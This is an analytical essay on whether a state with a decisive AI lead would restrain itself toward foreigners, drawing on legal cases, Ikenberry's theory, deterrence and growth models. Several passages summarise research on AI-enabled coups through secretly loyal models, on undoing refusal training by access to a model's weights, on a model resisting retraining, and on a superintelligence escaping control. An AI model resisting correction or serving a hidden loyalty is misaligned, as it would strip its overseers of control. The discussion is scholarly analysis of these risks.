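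*Boumediene* is the best evidence that a domestic court will protect foreigners in their own right, because no American citizen stood to gain much from it. But Justice Anthony Kennedy's opinion relied heavily on the separation of powers, and on the worry that the president and Congress could otherwise "switch the Constitution on or off at will," so the court was protecting its own authority as well as the prisoners. It also stressed that the United States had complete control of Guantánamo. In 2010 an appeals court refused the same right to challenge detention to foreigners whom the military had brought to Bagram, in Afghanistan. In 2020 the Supreme Court said that foreigners outside American territory have no rights under the Constitution.

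Redress for past harm was rarer still. A Senate committee found in 2014 that the CIA had held at least 26 people who did not meet its own standard for detention. One of them was Khaled el-Masri, a German car salesman whom the agency had mistaken for someone else. American courts dismissed his lawsuit because hearing it might reveal state secrets. The European Court of Human Rights ordered Macedonia, whose officers had handed him over, to pay him €60,000, but it had no jurisdiction over the United States. No CIA officer went to prison for torturing a detainee.

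The contrast with citizens was sharpest over drones. In March 2013 Senator Rand Paul filibustered for nearly thirteen hours to make the administration say whether it could use a drone to kill an American not engaged in combat on American soil. The attorney general wrote back the next day that it could not. American drones had by then killed at least two thousand people in Pakistan, and no senator had filibustered over those deaths.

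### War powers and emergency tariffs in 2026

In two disputes early in 2026, Congress and the Supreme Court dealt with a president who claimed very wide powers abroad. Congress had not authorized the 3 January raid on Caracas in which American forces captured Maduro. Venezuela's interior minister said about 100 people had died, and Cuba said 32 of them were Cubans.

Five days later the Senate voted 52 to 47 to take up a resolution against further hostilities in Venezuela without congressional approval, with five Republicans in favour. Trump attacked the five by name. Two of them changed their votes after Secretary of State Marco Rubio assured them that no American troops were in Venezuela and that the administration would ask Congress before any major operation there. On 14 January the resolution failed by 51 to 50, with the vice-president casting the deciding vote. A similar resolution failed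 in the House on 22 January on a tied vote of 215 to 215. If either had passed both chambers, Trump could have vetoed it.

The assurances had some value, and Venezuelans may be safer because of them. But senators were mostly defending Congress's power to declare war and the lives of American troops. None of the resolutions would have given the family of a dead Venezuelan anyone to complain to.

The existing law has the same bias. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to end unauthorized "hostilities" within 60 days. Patell and Guest point out that the executive branch has argued before that air strikes, such as those on Libya in 2011, do not count as hostilities, partly because American forces ran little risk. The Trump administration made much the same argument about its strikes on boats in the Caribbean. On this reading, the law protects American servicemen, and an attack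 is easier to justify when its victims are less able to shoot back.

The Supreme Court was far more effective over tariffs. Trump had used a 1977 law on international emergencies to tax imports from nearly every country, and to punish Brazil for prosecuting its former president, Jair Bolsonaro. On 20 February 2026 the court ruled 6–3, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that the law did not authorize tariffs. Trump announced a new tariff the same day under a different law, but that one limited him to 15 per cent and 150 days unless Congress agreed to more.

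Brazilian exporters gained from the ruling, but the plaintiffs were several American states and American importers, including a toy company and a wine merchant. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and the importers were paying the tax, so refunds were due to them rather than to foreign firms that had lost sales. The ruling left the president free to use the same law to freeze foreigners' property or forbid trade with them, as he had done to officials of the International Criminal Court. Those sanctions also restricted the freedom of two American human rights advocates to speak and work with the court. A federal judge in Maine blocked the sanctions for the advocates in 2025, but the foreign judges on the sanctions list got no relief.

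### What happens when rulers need fewer people

All these checks depend on the fact that a government cannot act alone. Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), observed that the governed are always stronger than their governors, who have only opinion to support them. A tyrant might drive his subjects like animals, but he had to lead at least his guards "like men, by their opinion."

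People outside a state have sometimes benefited when its soldiers turned against their government. In April 1974, Portuguese officers who were sick of fighting in Africa overthrew the dictatorship that kept sending them there, and Portugal's African colonies were independent by the end of 1975. The officers mainly wanted to end a war they could not win. Africans had given them that motive by fighting for thirteen years, but the same resistance would not have tired an army of machines.

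*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how AI could remove the need for soldiers and officials to cooperate in a coup. Until now, anyone who wanted to seize power illegally has had to persuade soldiers to fight and officials to keep the state running, and many attempts have failed because too few would. AI systems that could do this work might be designed to be loyal to one leader, or a few insiders might train secret loyalties into them. Or one small group might have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. The paper is about domestic coups, but a government needs the same soldiers and officials to attack a neighbour. A coup would also destroy the courts and elections that had given foreigners what little protection they had.

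Institutions could weaken without a coup. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare a state with very capable AI to one that lives on oil. A government that taxes its people's work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. If machines produce most of the wealth, it loses that reason, and people lose the power to strike or withhold taxes. The comparison is imperfect, since Norway was a firm democracy before it found oil and has remained one, and political scientists dispute how much oil harms democracy in general. But if Drago and Laine are even partly right, citizens would become more like outsiders, with formal rights but little leverage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) also points out that it is uncertain how stable a state that won an AI race would be at home.

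Even if the institutions survive, voters would have less reason to oppose wars in which none of their soldiers die. But they might also be less willing to support brutal attacks on foreigners, since risk to American soldiers raised support for nuclear strikes in the survey experiments.

Congress would also find it harder to know about operations. Patell and Guest examine a 2014 bill on consulting Congress that would have covered combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" and lasting more than a week. A strike by autonomous systems might involve no service members and end within hours. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can also limit reports of a covert operation to eight congressional leaders. Patell and Guest would tighten these rules, mostly as a signal to rivals, but making the president ask Congress helps foreigners only if Congress is inclined to refuse.

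Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, discusses the same danger in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He writes that even autocrats have had to rely on people to carry out their orders, and most people will refuse to do certain things. AI would have no such limits unless someone built them in. He wants democracies to arm themselves with AI against autocracies, but he rules out using it for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home. He is less strict about autonomous weapons, which he thinks have legitimate uses in defence. His firmest limits protect a democracy's own citizens. That makes sense if the main fear is tyranny at home, but it leaves foreigners with roughly as little protection as Mill described.

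### Training AI systems to refuse

If machines replace the soldiers and clerks who might have refused orders, the machines' makers could try to design them to refuse too. In January 2026 Anthropic published a document it calls a constitution, which describes how its Claude models should think and behave and is used to train them. In it, Anthropic observes that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed many people's help, and asks Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands." It wants Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if Anthropic gives the order.

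At My Lai most of the soldiers obeyed their orders, and Thompson was an exception. If a model were successfully trained to refuse such orders, every copy would refuse, so this might work better than relying on people. But whoever controls the training can also change every copy at once, whereas a ruler who wants a more obedient human army has to replace thousands of people, and others will notice. Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can cheaply undo the usual methods of teaching it to refuse. A government could seize the weights, order the company to retrain the model, or build its own.

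A model could in theory resist retraining, but under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not. It may object openly and decline to take part, but it should not deceive its overseers or sabotage their attempts to correct it. Anthropic reasons that training is unreliable, and that a model with bad values would be dangerous to everyone if it resisted correction. This is a sensible choice, but it means the model's refusal lasts only as long as the people in charge of it want it to. The constitution covers only Anthropic's general-purpose models, and the company says it trains some others for specialized uses.

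Foreigners face a further problem that better security would not solve. The constitution tells Claude to judge whether power is legitimate by asking whether it was gained by fair means such as elections, whether courts, a free press and other institutions can check it, and whether it is used openly. A democracy that openly voted to take something from a weaker country could pass most of these tests. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that guide AI systems. This would at least give the systems a reason to refuse to harm outsiders, though it would be just as easy to train away.

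In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made clear that the company did not object to lawful intelligence work against foreigners. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and within hours the department reached an agreement with OpenAI, a rival developer, though OpenAI said the agreement contained similar limits.

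## Whether long-run self-interest gives a dominant state reason to bind itself

A state whose voters and courts do little for foreigners may still treat them well because it expects to benefit. Robbing a weak neighbour might benefit a state this year, but if it will deal with the same neighbours for decades, it also has to consider how they will respond. The political scientist John Ikenberry therefore argues that very strong states should accept limits on their own power out of self-interest.

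### The bargain Ikenberry describes

*After Victory* (Ikenberry 2001) compares what the winners of great wars did afterwards, chiefly in 1815, 1919 and 1945. Winning such a war suddenly increases a state's power. The state can then dominate others, go home and leave them to their quarrels, or try to build an order that they will support willingly. Weaker states fear both domination and abandonment, so the winner has to reassure them about both before they will cooperate.

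In the preface to *Po zwycięstwie*, the Polish edition of *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2019) gives two reasons for the leading state to want other states' cooperation. First, the order is easier to enforce when others accept it as legitimate, as Finnemore also argues. Second, the state's lead will shrink as other countries recover from the war, but rules it writes at the height of its power can go on benefiting it after they have caught up. Ikenberry's example is the International Monetary Fund, which has strengthened and prolonged American economic influence.

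Weaker states get a somewhat more predictable and cooperative leading state, and regular channels for arguing with it. They also need help soon because they have to rebuild. The leading state can wait, so it gives up some of what it could take now in return for cooperation later.

Ikenberry thinks a wider gap in power makes this bargain more likely. The leading state has more to offer and can more easily give up short-term gains, while the other states have more to fear and so more reason to want rules. His best example is the period from 1944 to 1951, when the United States led the creation of the IMF, the United Nations, NATO and a security treaty with Japan. He admits that the United States tried to bind other states while leaving itself as free as possible, but argues that the institutions still limited it.

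Ikenberry compares the resulting order to a constitution. The losers of an election accept defeat because the winners cannot do whatever they like and will have to face the voters again. An international order is likewise constitutional to the extent that it limits what a state can do with an advantage. Ikenberry presents this as a matter of degree and says that no postwar settlement has fully matched the ideal.

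### Why weaker states might believe the promise

Nobody can enforce a promise made by the strongest state, so the bargain works only if weaker states have some other reason to believe the promise. Ikenberry thinks democracy gives them one. A democracy debates its foreign policy in public, so other governments can see changes coming. They also have what he calls "voice opportunities", meaning they can put their case to legislators, officials and newspapers.

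Autocracies find it harder to make binding commitments. After Napoleon's defeat, the great powers discussed a general guarantee of one another's security, but Ikenberry says it failed mainly because they could not make such commitments. Russia's foreign policy, for instance, depended on the personal and rather eccentric views of Tsar Alexander I.

The settlement of 1919 fits Ikenberry's theory less well. Most of the leading victors were democracies, and Woodrow Wilson had ambitious plans for a League of Nations, but the United States never joined. Ikenberry blames Wilson's stubbornness and a series of missed opportunities. The American constitution also played a part, because the treaty needed the support of two-thirds of the Senate and did not get it. Divided government makes it hard for a state to bind itself in the first place, even though it can also make the state's promises hard to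 break later.

Ikenberry expects a bargain to become harder to leave once it is in place. Companies, ministries and armies plan around it, and many of them will resist a leader who wants to withdraw. In *American power and the empire of capitalist democracy*, Ikenberry (2001) distinguishes this kind of order from one that rests on coercion or one that lasts only because the strong state provides useful services such as military protection. He adds that America's distance from Europe and Asia makes its power less frightening there.

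The bargain has never covered everyone. Ikenberry acknowledges in the 2019 preface that it worked best among rich industrial democracies, and that the United States dominated Latin America and the Middle East more crudely. His own theory helps explain why. West Germany had factories, soldiers and a long border with the Soviet bloc, so its cooperation was valuable to the United States. Nicaragua had much less to offer. Self-interest gives strong states a reason to restrain themselves towards useful partners, but many of the outsiders most at risk are not useful.

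### Whether institutions bind the state that built them

Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, called Ikenberry's book a "hugely successful first step" but doubted that institutions effectively limit a dominant state's power. In *Institutionalized Disagreement*, an exchange of letters published the next year, Jervis, Nau and Schweller discuss Schweller's main objection, which is that a strong state can use an institution it controls to bind weaker states without being bound itself, while an institution independent of the strong state lacks the power to bind it.

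Schweller argued instead that America's allies stayed loyal after the Cold War because they shared its goals and trusted its intentions, and that NATO was a result of that trust. He also pointed out that the United States had hardly behaved like a restrained state. Since the Cold War it had enlarged NATO and sent troops to Haiti, Somalia, the Persian Gulf and the Balkans.

His dilemma is too simple, because a government can control an institution and still lose by ignoring it, much as a company's owner can break a contract with a supplier but may then have trouble finding another. But that loss comes from what the other members can do in response, so it will be small if they can do little.

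Robert Jervis agreed that institutions are too weak to stop a major power once its leaders have decided to break the rules. But he thought Schweller was looking at the wrong moment, because institutions can affect, long before a crisis, what leaders want and which options they have. West Germany never built nuclear weapons, partly because NATO met many of its needs for security and status. Jervis also cited a Politburo meeting of December 1981 at which Mikhail Suslov, the Soviet party's chief ideologist, argued against sending troops into Poland, saying that the Soviet Union had done so much work for peace that it could not now change its position.

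But West Germany was not the dominant member of its alliance, and Soviet leaders had other reasons to stay out of Poland, including a war in Afghanistan. Jervis himself says the power and insularity of the United States let it resist much of this influence, so on the whole he finds Schweller more convincing than Ikenberry.

Waltz, who thinks institutions last only while they suit strong states, treats NATO as a way of prolonging American control over European policy. In 1991, for example, an American official wrote to European members warning them against forming independent positions on defence. Ikenberry could accept much of this, because he also thinks institutions extend the leading state's power. He and Waltz disagree about whether institutions also limit that power.

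Waltz's main example of a state discarding its own rules is the "Nixon shocks" of 1971. The United States had promised to exchange other governments' dollars for gold at $35 an ounce, under the monetary system it helped design at Bretton Woods in 1944. By 1971 foreigners held far more dollars than the United States could redeem. On 15 August President Nixon suspended the exchange and put a 10 per cent surcharge on many imports, without consulting America's allies. In December they agreed to let their currencies rise against the dollar, and he lifted the surcharge. The United States never resumed exchanging dollars for gold.

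This supports Waltz and poses a problem for Ikenberry, who expects a leading state to build institutions as insurance against its own decline. When its economic lead shrank, the United States dropped the rule that had become expensive and made its partners bear part of the cost. It did not abandon the rest of the system, though. It stayed in the IMF and went on negotiating lower tariffs, presumably because both still suited it.

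### How the option of acting alone changes the bargain

Even a state that intends to break no rules can use the threat of leaving to get better terms. In *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, Voeten (2001) mathematically modeled bargaining between a superpower and other states that hold vetoes. If the superpower can act outside the Council, alone or with an ally, it can get the others to approve things they would otherwise have vetoed, though it usually still has to settle for less than it wants.

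Suppose that members of the UN Security Council are discussing an intervention, on a scale from 0 for doing nothing to 10 for a full invasion. The superpower wants 10, and another member with a veto wants 0. If the superpower could not act without approval, the other member would veto any intervention. But if the superpower can invade alone, and doing so leaves it 4 points worse off than invading with approval, it will accept any compromise above 6. The other member prefers any such compromise to a full invasion, so the two can agree on something between 6 and 10.

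The other member can extract at most 4 points, the amount the superpower would lose by acting alone. If the superpower would lose only 1 point, it would accept nothing below 9, and if it would lose nothing, it would concede nothing. The Security Council would still meet and vote, but its approval would add nothing to what the superpower could do alone.

Voeten also found that uncertainty about whether the superpower would act alone can lead to an outcome everyone wanted to avoid. In the example, the other member might wrongly believe that the superpower would have to give up 8 points to act alone, and so offer only 3. The superpower would then invade, although both would have preferred a compromise at 7.

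In Ikenberry's bargain, too, a leading state gives weaker states a say because it would lose something by acting without them. The less it would lose, the less say it has to give them. A wider gap in power may therefore encourage the bargain up to a point, as he argues, and then undermine it.

### What Iraq and Trump did to the theory

The Iraq war led Ikenberry to separate a strong version of his theory from a weak one. In the strong version, institutions bind the United States so tightly that it can depart from them drastically only with great difficulty, if at all. In the weak version, it can break the rules whenever it wants but loses legitimacy and cooperation when it does. After Iraq he found the weak version more plausible. He suggested that President George W. Bush's second term could be read as an attempt to retreat from acting alone because doing so had proved so damaging.

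Brooks and Wohlforth argued in 2008 that the Iraq war had not done the damage to America's reputation that its critics had feared, according to *World Out of Balance* (2011), a journal issue about their book. Other governments went on working with Washington when it suited them or when they had no choice.

Trump's first term cast further doubt on the theory. In *Reflections on After Victory*, Ikenberry (2019) describes the administration's policy as a "radical assault" on the US-built order. In the preface he concedes that this order was weaker and more conditional than the strong version of the theory implied, and that the idea that institutions become steadily harder to leave now looked a bit fanciful. The theory had also left out domestic politics. It assumed that the most powerful state would want to shape the world around it, but American voters had chosen a president who was hostile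 to that project.

He still found some support for the theory. Foreign leaders reacted to Trump as if he were breaking a bargain, which suggests they had believed there was one. NATO survived. When Trump withdrew the United States from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among twelve countries, the other eleven went ahead without it. This shows that institutions can outlast a strong state's interest in them, but not that they restrained that state.

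American policy in 2025 and 2026 has tested even the weak version. In July 2025 the European Union accepted an American tariff of 15 per cent on most of its exports and did not retaliate. Its trade commissioner said the deal was also about security and Ukraine. Ikenberry describes American protection as one half of a bargain, but here Europe's dependence on that protection gave the United States leverage and made it hard for Europe to punish a breach of the trading rules.

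The Greenland dispute went differently. In January 2026 Trump threatened new tariffs on Denmark and seven other European countries that opposed his attempt to acquire the island. European governments discussed retaliation, share prices fell, and he dropped the threat within days. It is hard to say which pressure mattered most, but the episode suggests that the United States still had something to lose. In the same week Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that the old order was not coming back and urged middle-sized powers to work together. If they do, American policy may eventually harm the United States itself.

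The alliance's other foundation, in Schweller's account, was trust in American intentions, and that has weakened too. After Vice-President JD Vance criticized European governments at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, the conference's outgoing chairman, Christoph Heusgen, who had advised Angela Merkel on foreign policy for twelve years, said he feared that their "common value base is not that common anymore." If Schweller is right that the alliance depended on shared values, its institutions will not hold it together without them.

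### When keeping a promise pays

Much of this disagreement is about the size of a few quantities, and a simple calculation shows how they interact. Suppose a state can gain an amount *g* once by breaking a promise. Other countries then cooperate less, so it loses an amount *c* in every later year. The state's discount factor *d*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much it cares about the future. If *d* is 0.9, a loss of 1 next year matters as much as a loss of 0.9 today, and a loss of 1 in two years matters as much as a loss of 0.81 today.

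The future losses are worth *dc* + *d*²*c* + *d*³*c* and so on, which adds up to *dc*/(1 − *d*). The state does better by keeping its promise if *g* is no larger than this sum. If *g* is 10, *d* is 0.9 and *c* is 5, the future losses come to 45, so the state should keep its promise. If *c* is only 1, they come to 9, and the state should break it.

The weak version of Ikenberry's theory amounts to the claim that *c* is above zero. That is probably true of the United States, but a small cost will not outweigh a large gain. The calculation also assumes that other countries never resume cooperation. If their refusal cost the state 5 a year but ended after two years, the total cost would be about 8.6, and the state would gain by breaking its promise. Refusing to cooperate usually hurts the other countries too, so they may well stop.

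The leaders also need to care enough about the future. With *c* at 5, the state complies only if *d* is at least two-thirds. A president with two years left in office may give much less weight than that to what happens in twenty years, even if the country would suffer for it.

If nobody can withhold anything the state needs, *c* is zero, and the future losses are zero for any *d* below 1, however patient the state is. A state that AI had made almost self-sufficient would be close to this case.

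A dominant state might still worry about losing its position. Suppose that *c* is zero, but that each year its dominance has a chance *p* of ending, after which its victims inflict a single loss *L* on it for the breach. The chance that this happens in the first year is *p*, in the second year (1 − *p*)*p*, and so on. The discounted expected losses add up to *dpL*/(1 − *d*(1 − *p*)). The table shows the results for a breach that gains 10, with *d* at 0.9 and *L* at 50.

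| Yearly cost of lost cooperation | Yearly chance that dominance ends | Expected future cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | not counted | 45 | comply |
| 1 | not counted | 9 | breach |
| 0 | 5% | about 15.5 | comply |
| 0 | 2% | about 7.6 | breach |
| 0 | 0% | 0 | breach |

The last three rows describe equally strong states that nobody can punish today. They differ only in how long they expect that to last. With these numbers, a state does better by breaking its promise if it puts its chance of losing dominance below about 2.8 per cent a year, which means it expects to stay dominant for more than about 36 years on average.

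Threatening heavier reprisals does little to deter a state whose lead is nearly permanent. If the state had a one in a thousand chance of losing its lead each year, its victims would have to threaten a loss of more than 1,100 to deter a breach that gained the state 10. No threat would be enough if the state had no chance of losing its lead.

How long the lead will last therefore matters as much as how large it is. Ikenberry's argument already included this condition. His victorious state is "sitting on a declining power base", a phrase Nau quotes from the book, and accepts limits partly because it expects to need the institutions later. Ikenberry notes in the preface that some officials under George W. Bush thought American dominance might sustain itself. If it did, he says, partners and international legitimacy would seem much less valuable.

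### Fear of reprisal

The Melians made an argument of this kind to the Athenians in 416 BC when they warned that Athens might one day need mercy itself. In Thucydides' account, the Athenians replied that they did not fear the end of their empire, because a ruling power such as Sparta does not treat the defeated so harshly, so they evidently thought *L* was small.

Eleven years later Sparta destroyed the Athenian fleet. The historian Xenophon writes that nobody in Athens slept the night the news arrived, because people expected to suffer what they had done to the Melians and others. Corinth and Thebes wanted to destroy the city. Sparta refused, saying it would not enslave a Greek city that had done great service in the wars against Persia. Athens lost its empire, its walls and nearly all its remaining ships, but its people survived.

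So the Athenians had judged Sparta fairly well, and the loss they suffered had little to do with Melos. This seriously weakens the argument from reprisal, because the people who defeat a dominant state may not be the people it wronged and may care about other things. Fear of reprisal also restrains a state only if it expects gentler treatment for behaving well. If its rivals would ruin it regardless, it gains nothing by sparing their friends. Athens did benefit from its earlier services to Greece, which is some evidence that good conduct can be rewarded decades later.

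A state that fears reprisal can also try to make its dominance permanent. In the calculation, a state with a 5 per cent yearly chance of losing its position complies because a breach carries an expected loss of about 15.5. If it can cut that chance to 2 per cent by disarming its rivals or keeping them poor, the expected loss falls to about 7.6. The state then does better by breaking its promise and entrenching itself than by complying, provided the extra measures cost less than about 2.4.

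Past wrongs strengthen this temptation, because a state with many victims has more to fear from losing power. Pericles told the Athenians in 430 BC that taking their empire might have been wrong, but letting it go would be dangerous because the people they ruled hated them for it. When Mytilene, an allied city on the island of Lesbos, revolted two years later, Athens put down the revolt and executed the men it held most responsible, about a thousand according to the surviving text of Thucydides.

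## Which sources of leverage an AI lead would remove and which would remain

Athens depended on grain shipped from the Black Sea. When Sparta cut off the supply after destroying the Athenian fleet in 405 BC, the city starved until it surrendered. The United States is also vulnerable, because it imports chips and minerals, borrows from foreigners, sells to them, keeps bases on their territory, and could not stop a large Russian or Chinese nuclear attack. Advanced AI might reduce each of these vulnerabilities, but by different means and at different speeds.

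### The American lead in December 2026

The strongest public AI models are American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. The United States also has far more computing power. In a dataset of AI supercomputers that the research group Epoch AI published in 2025, about 75 per cent of the capacity was in the United States and 15 per cent in China, though the dataset covered only a small part of the world's total.

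American policy does not consistently protect this lead. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) includes "establishing global dominance through technology exports" in its plan for American AI dominance, but exports also help other countries catch up. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips and now lets Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They doubt that the two countries are really racing. China does not talk or act in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and neither country has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race.

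### The case for a decisive lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a decisive lead in his 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and speed it up so much that a lead of a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from far superior ones. The leading country would then use its systems to design weapons and run robot factories. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he wrote that the resulting advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents." He thought the United States should offer its rivals a deal once American victory was certain. It would promise to share the benefits and leave them alone if they gave up the race, but they would have no means of enforcing that promise.

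Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the leader in AI would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage if the technology spread gradually through the world's economies, as steam power did. To gain that advantage, the leader would also have to undermine its rivals' ability to threaten nuclear retaliation.

Rendall and colleagues think AI may already be starting to speed up its own development, because AI agents do much of the engineering. They also warn that if a superintelligent system escaped human control, it would itself be the dominant power, and the country that built it would be as exposed to it as everyone else.

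### Nuclear retaliation

Nuclear weapons set the firmest limit on what the United States can do to another great power. The political scientist James Fearon, in his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), gives the example of North Korea, which has 7 per cent of America's population and a minuscule economy but is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear weapons. He compares conflict between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war, and a weaker state that cares more can outbid a stronger one.

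This protection depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and deterrence for *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, told 80,000 Hours that a state could remove a rival's second-strike capability by destroying all of its weapons at once, disabling the networks that carry the order to launch, or building missile defences good enough to stop any missiles that survived its attack.

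Missile submarines are probably the hardest weapons to destroy. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and radar barely penetrates seawater. In February 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other. AI could help find submarines by combining faint traces from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. But a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker would have to locate every submarine at the same moment. The defender could also deploy many decoys, such as loudspeakers playing recordings of a submarine.

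Fearon adds that a country can defend its deterrent without advanced AI. It could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, keep submarines in a lake such as Baikal, or hide small bombs in the attacker's cities in advance, bringing them in along drug-smuggling routes. A general could choose a line of attack by tossing a coin in private, which no AI could predict. An attacker cannot rehearse a disarming strike, so thousands of steps would have to go right the first time.

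*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that most of these obstacles are a matter of cost. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. Missile defence would then bankrupt the defender. If AI lowered the price of the interceptor to $100,000, the defender could afford to stop every missile its rival built. Cheap manufacturing would also make it affordable to follow submarines with satellites and underwater drones. Very accurate weapons could be small enough to kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which might make leaders more willing to use them.

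Pimpale's figures support a weaker conclusion. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, but his example needs a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would only bring the interceptor's cost down to the missile's. Even a tenfold cut may be optimistic. At the two American rocket companies he examines, research and administration make up between about half and 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all that work for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two or three, and the $10 million interceptor would still cost at least $3 million. Pimpale replies that cheaper engineering would also make components cheaper. He cites the devices satellites use to find their orientation, which can sell for over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. He is probably right, but this means the AI lead would have to transform a long chain of suppliers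 as well as a few laboratories.

Speed matters at least as much as cost. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that military technology has always advanced slowly enough for rivals to protect their arsenals in time, and that automated research could put the United States years or decades ahead before its rivals reacted. Winter-Levy agrees that a very fast advance could create a dangerous period, but says armed forces would still need time to test new systems and rewrite their plans. Lalwani adds that a president might well doubt a machine's finding that it had located every Chinese nuclear weapon.

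Rendall and colleagues object that Fearon is too quick to discount superintelligence because nobody can define it. They point out that people found viruses hard to imagine before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. This is fair, but some of Fearon's limits, such as the coin toss and the lack of a rehearsal, apply to any intelligence. Because of these limits, an attacker could never be certain of success. A leader might still take the gamble, especially one who thought that losing two cities was very different from losing twenty.

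Nuclear deterrence will therefore probably survive a gradual advance in AI, but nobody can be confident that it would survive a sudden one. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Many others are protected by an ally's, and the rest have no such protection. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize land from a country without nuclear weapons. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argued at LawAI in 2025 that the winner of the AI race will not "rule the world" if deterrence holds. Even then, the winner could rule much of the world, because deterrence doesn't protect every country.

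### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also become dominant without attacking anyone, a possibility Tom Davidson explores in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Today an economy cannot quickly turn its output into more workers. It could if machines were able to do all physical and mental work, and a larger economy might then grow faster than a smaller one.

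Davidson's simplest model shows how a modest lead could become an enormous one if each country's growth rate is proportional to its size. Output at time *t* is *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is the starting output and *k* is a constant. If two economies start at 2 and 1 and *k* is 0.01, they grow at first by 2 and 1 per cent a year. The larger is six times the size of the smaller after 40 years and 26 times after 48. The formula gives infinite output for the larger economy at 50 years, so it must break down before then.

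Countries that trade with one another grow as a group. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow a united opposition. He thinks the United States might reach that share, because Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar gain would give the United States about 70 per cent.

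The British comparison is weaker than it looks. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Britain's share of world output rose only about threefold between 1700 and 1870, from 3 to 9 per cent. If American output tripled relative to everyone else's, the United States would have almost exactly half, which is Davidson's threshold. Britain's lead also shrank as Germany and the United States adopted its methods.

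Economists disagree widely about whether AI will speed up economic growth. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Daron Acemoglu's projection that AI will raise American productivity by 0.71 per cent over ten years with scenarios by Anton Korinek in which the economy grows by 18 per cent a year. If Acemoglu's figure is right, AI would not make any country's economy outgrow the others.

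Davidson himself considers imitation the most serious objection. The leader has to invent each technology, while others can copy it. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their systems' advice to, say, German manufacturers, who would then build the new robots in Germany. To stop this, the US government would have to ban many profitable sales. Davidson can imagine that happening after a coup, or if the United States and its allies joined together to exclude authoritarian countries. In the second case, each ally would still have something to withhold from the United States.

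Spying would help the countries that fell behind. In another chapter of the Perry World House volume, Miles Brundage cites a finding by experts at the research institute RAND that leading AI companies are years away from keeping out the most capable state hackers. In the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a reader replying to Davidson argues that leaks would nearly stop once AIs replaced human researchers, because no people would know the secrets. The reader thinks that even a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow the rest if they did not attack it or cut off its trade. The argument about leaks may be right for research secrets, but foreign buyers can still learn from a product such as a robot by taking it apart.

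Imitation can also happen openly. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka reported in December that it ranked first among downloadable models on one independent index.

Davidson suggests a way that a country far ahead in AI could stay ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that claimed most of the rest during a temporary lead could make that lead permanent. This prospect is remote, but it matters here because a state that never expects to lose its position has no reason to fear reprisal.

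### Chips and minerals

For now the American lead depends on foreign suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, largely in Taiwan, though it has begun production in Arizona. TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third for a time. He adds that a country whose economy doubled every year would soon make up the loss, so its government might accept it.

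China can hurt American industry by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that go into the magnets in cars, missiles and robots. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of these metals in response to American tariffs, and the following month Ford had to close a Chicago factory for a week because it could not get magnets. In October China announced much wider controls, and President Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100 per cent. By the end of that month he had dropped the threat, China had suspended the new controls for a year, and Washington had suspended some of its own export restrictions.

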